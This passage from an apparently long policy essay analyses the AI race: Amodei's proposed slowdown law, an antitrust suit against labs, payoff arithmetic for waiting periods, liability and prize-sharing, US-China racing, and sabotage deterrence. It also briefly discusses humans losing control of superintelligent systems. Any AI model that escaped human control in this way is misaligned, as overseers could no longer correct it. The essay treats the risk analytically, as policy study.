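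Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him on the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies. They argued that the leaders had illegally agreed to slow down, which would leave customers with less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one.

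Whatever its merits, the suit makes it harder for labs to reassure each other. Each lab would like to know when its rivals plan to train their next models and how large those models will be, but competitors who exchange that kind of information risk being sued. A law that bound every lab would avoid this problem, because the labs wouldn't have to agree on anything among themselves.

Amodei's November essay outlines such a law. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block models with inadequate safeguards. A lab would also have to wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days, during which the new model may do safety research.

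The effect of the wait depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. Suppose a lab needs 180 days to build its next model with the help of its current one, which it keeps using during the wait.

| How much the new model speeds up research | Time to the next model with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 150 days | 152 days | 163 days |
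| 2 times | 90 days | 97 days | 128 days |
| 10 times | 18 days | 31 days | 86 days |

A 75-day wait adds only 8% to the time until the next generation when the new model is slightly better, but makes that time almost five times as long when AI research is accelerating out of control. These figures support Amodei's comparison of the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would cause a much smaller delay in the dangerous case. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays Reuters' observation that the company's voluntary wait is far shorter than the one it wants in law. The gap roughly measures how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to wait too. A lab might get around any such rule by splitting one large advance into several small ones, none of which counts as a much stronger model.

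David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, called the plan regulatory capture. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes his argument that the rules impose fixed costs "that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He is right that fixed costs burden small companies more. If compliance costs $50 million a year, it takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in annual revenue and half at a company with $100 million. Congress could exempt small models, but safety advocates worry about those too, because users can download them and remove the safeguards.

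An exemption wouldn't help a new company that wanted to build frontier models. Keeping that company out may be worth the higher prices if alignment is hard, because there would be one fewer developer in the race. If alignment is easy, the rules would protect a few rich firms from competition for little gain in safety. Trump's complaint was nearly the opposite of Sacks's. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him asking when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

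Other critics want much more than Amodei does. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a permanent ban on superintelligence. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman suggested shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with labs proving their safeguards before each new threshold. They warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. If they are right, easy alignment wouldn't by itself justify building as fast as possible.

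Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer would help because a pause that included China would remove only the first reason.

### American policy and Chinese conduct

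At a White House event on September 29, Trump described AI as a contest between countries with a winner, a loser and "probably" no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. There, he and six technology executives signed an accord in which companies promise internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord sets no limit on capability or pace, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in court.

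American conduct has not consistently matched the slogan. In June the government delayed new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks protested that the country was departing "at our peril" from a strategy of winning through innovation. Washington has also let Nvidia sell some highly capable chips to China. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that it has not consistently adopted a racing posture. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded.

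The public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is thin. Rendall and colleagues don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that claims of such a race come almost entirely from "US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government treats their products as vital to national survival, though some of these people probably believe what they say. But Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 news report that describes Chinese talk of superintelligence as just beginning. A country that can't get enough advanced chips may also look much like one that has chosen not to race.

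Washington therefore has to decide which mistake would be worse. In the RAND example from earlier, where *c* is the shared harm from haste, suppose *c* is 30. If the United States accelerates when China would have held back, and China responds by racing too, the United States gets 30 instead of 60, a loss of 30. If it holds back while China races, it gets 10 instead of 30, a loss of 20. When *c* is 10, the first loss falls to 10 and the second stays at 20. So the more dangerous a government thinks haste is, the more it should worry about starting an unnecessary race relative to being fooled.

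### Whether slowing down is realistic

Grace argues that the many people who think a slower pace would be better but impossible underestimate how often people hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Researchers on recombinant DNA organised their own moratorium and then agreed which experiments to prohibit. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, even though no treaty coordinates the countries that abstain. A scientist in China who edited babies' genes went to prison.

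Grace also thinks commercial pressure is weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

She thinks coordination can happen without a world government or a treaty that everyone is tempted to break. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand, because people know that eating it would do them no good. If an unaligned superintelligence would very probably destroy its makers, building one is similarly pointless, and the main task is to make sure everybody knows it. Slowing down can also involve ordinary decisions, such as funders moving money to less dangerous research, labs agreeing in advance when they would pause, or journals limiting what they publish.

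The comparison with sand is strongest when alignment is very hard. If a careful developer has a good chance of success, some people will want to build the system even though they know the risk. Most of the technologies in Grace's examples also offered no military advantage, and countries have shown less restraint with those that did. Several countries built nuclear weapons despite the dangers, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing a treaty against it. Grace can point out that far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than could have built them. Her examples are good evidence that people can slow a technology for years, which is all that many proposals for AI require, but weaker evidence that they can stop a rivalry between great powers.

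She wrote in 2022, when AI companies had less revenue and political influence than they do now, but when hardly any industry leaders were asking for limits.

### Changing the payoffs

A government that can't rely on goodwill can try to make racing less attractive or restraint less dangerous.

Verified agreements do this by making cheating risky. In the RAND example with *c* at 10, a country gains 10 by accelerating while its rival holds back. A penalty above 20 would deter cheating if inspectors caught it half the time, and a penalty above about 11 would be enough if they caught it nine times in ten. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying promises between companies, and compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Inspectors checking agreements between states would probably have to concentrate on chips and data centres.

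AI is harder to count than missiles, and a state may refuse the monitoring needed to count it. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a project that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 1,600 in four years. An agreement based on counting chips could gain time for safety work, but governments would have to keep tightening it.

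States can deter each other by threatening sabotage, without any agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), calling it mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that tries to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project, first by covert cyberattacks and if necessary by striking its data centres. In the RAND example, a head start is worth 20 and the shared harm is 10, so accelerating alone is no longer worthwhile if sabotage would wipe out the head start more than half the time.

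Nobody knows whether cyberattacks could do that reliably, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. A deterrent also needs a clear threshold, and governments can't measure their rivals' progress well enough to set one. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The threat would therefore become more believable as time ran out, which is also when it would be most dangerous.

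Liability could restore the deterrent that is missing from Tan's race, where the shared catastrophe drops out of the decision to go first. A legal penalty L that falls only on the company that deployed the system doesn't drop out. Adding it to Tan's payoffs, the advantage of going first becomes

(1 − 2S)πV − I − (1 − π)L

With the numbers used before (a prize V of 100, a success probability π of 70%, an investment I of 10 and no share S for the loser), the advantage is 60 without liability and falls to zero when liability L reaches 200. But a company can't pay twice what the prize is worth, and after a real catastrophe there may be no court to make it pay. Liability is therefore more useful against smaller failures, which courts can still punish. Sacks argued in September that product liability, not an approval regime, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar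 tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei wants to keep liability but doesn't think it is enough alone, and the arithmetic supports him for the largest risks.

Sharing the prize reduces the incentive to race. In the same example, neither company wants to go first if the loser gets at least 43% of the prize. If liability also costs a failed leader 100, about 21% is enough. Rivals could exchange shares in each other's companies beforehand, which would be harder to go back on than a promise, but antitrust authorities might object to that even more than to a joint slowdown.

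A lab or government can also move spending from capability to safety without waiting for others to act. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 people from its main capability teams to alignment and security. A state benefits more from safety work if it shares the results. If two states are equally likely to finish first and each has a 40% risk of failure, a discovery that cuts that risk to 30% lowers the overall risk by 10 percentage points if both use it, but by only 5 if one keeps it secret. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail. The gain would shrink if developers used the safer methods as a reason to go faster, and moving money won't achieve much if safety work mainly needs time.

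Finally, a state can prepare to come second. A state that can ride out a nuclear first strike with enough weapons left to retaliate doesn't have to fire early. It could prepare for AI in a similar way by protecting its nuclear forces, power grid and communications against a more advanced rival, and by getting ready to adopt new systems quickly. This makes defeat less frightening, so restraint requires less trust. In the earlier example from Papenhausen's model, a state that feared losing badly had to be 67% sure that its rival would show restraint. If losing were no worse than a world without superintelligence, 29% would be enough. These defences might be useless against a real superintelligence, but they would help against anything weaker, and they don't make a rival's system more dangerous.

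### Six cases

The right mix of these measures depends on how hard alignment is and how rivals behave. In the table, alignment is easy if a few years of work would remove nearly all the risk, middling if each further year would remove a large part of it, and very hard if decades might not be enough. The entries also draw on earlier results about when restraint is stable and what a lead is worth. For a lab, diplomacy means dealing with competitors and supporting rules that bind them all.

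| Alignment | Rivals | Capability spending | Safety spending | Diplomacy | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Race regardless | Enough to lead, or at least to keep level | Moderate, mostly for testing and preventing misuse | Promises not to use a lead for domination | A rival's victory would be much worse than one's own, and the race won't start a war |
| Easy | Reciprocate | In line with ordinary demand | Moderate | Limits on military use, with penalties for cheating | Inspectors catch enough cheating for the penalties to work |
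| Middling | Race regardless | Enough to stay near the frontier without provoking rivals to speed up | A large increase, with the results shared | Evidence of danger that rivals can check for themselves | The developer will actually spend any lead on safety |
| Middling | Reciprocate | Slower, in step with rivals | The largest increase, because each year of work achieves most | Verified limits on pace, as the first priority | Each side can detect cheating before it produces a decisive lead |
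| Very hard | Race regardless | Cut to what safety research and monitoring need | Long-term research, and tests that might change rivals' minds | Pressure through sanctions and chip supplies | Winning is worth little, because the winner's system would probably fail too |
| Very hard | Reciprocate | Held at a level that developers can control | Steady funding for decades | A lasting ban that covers research as well as chips | Governments can keep enforcing the ban as algorithms improve |
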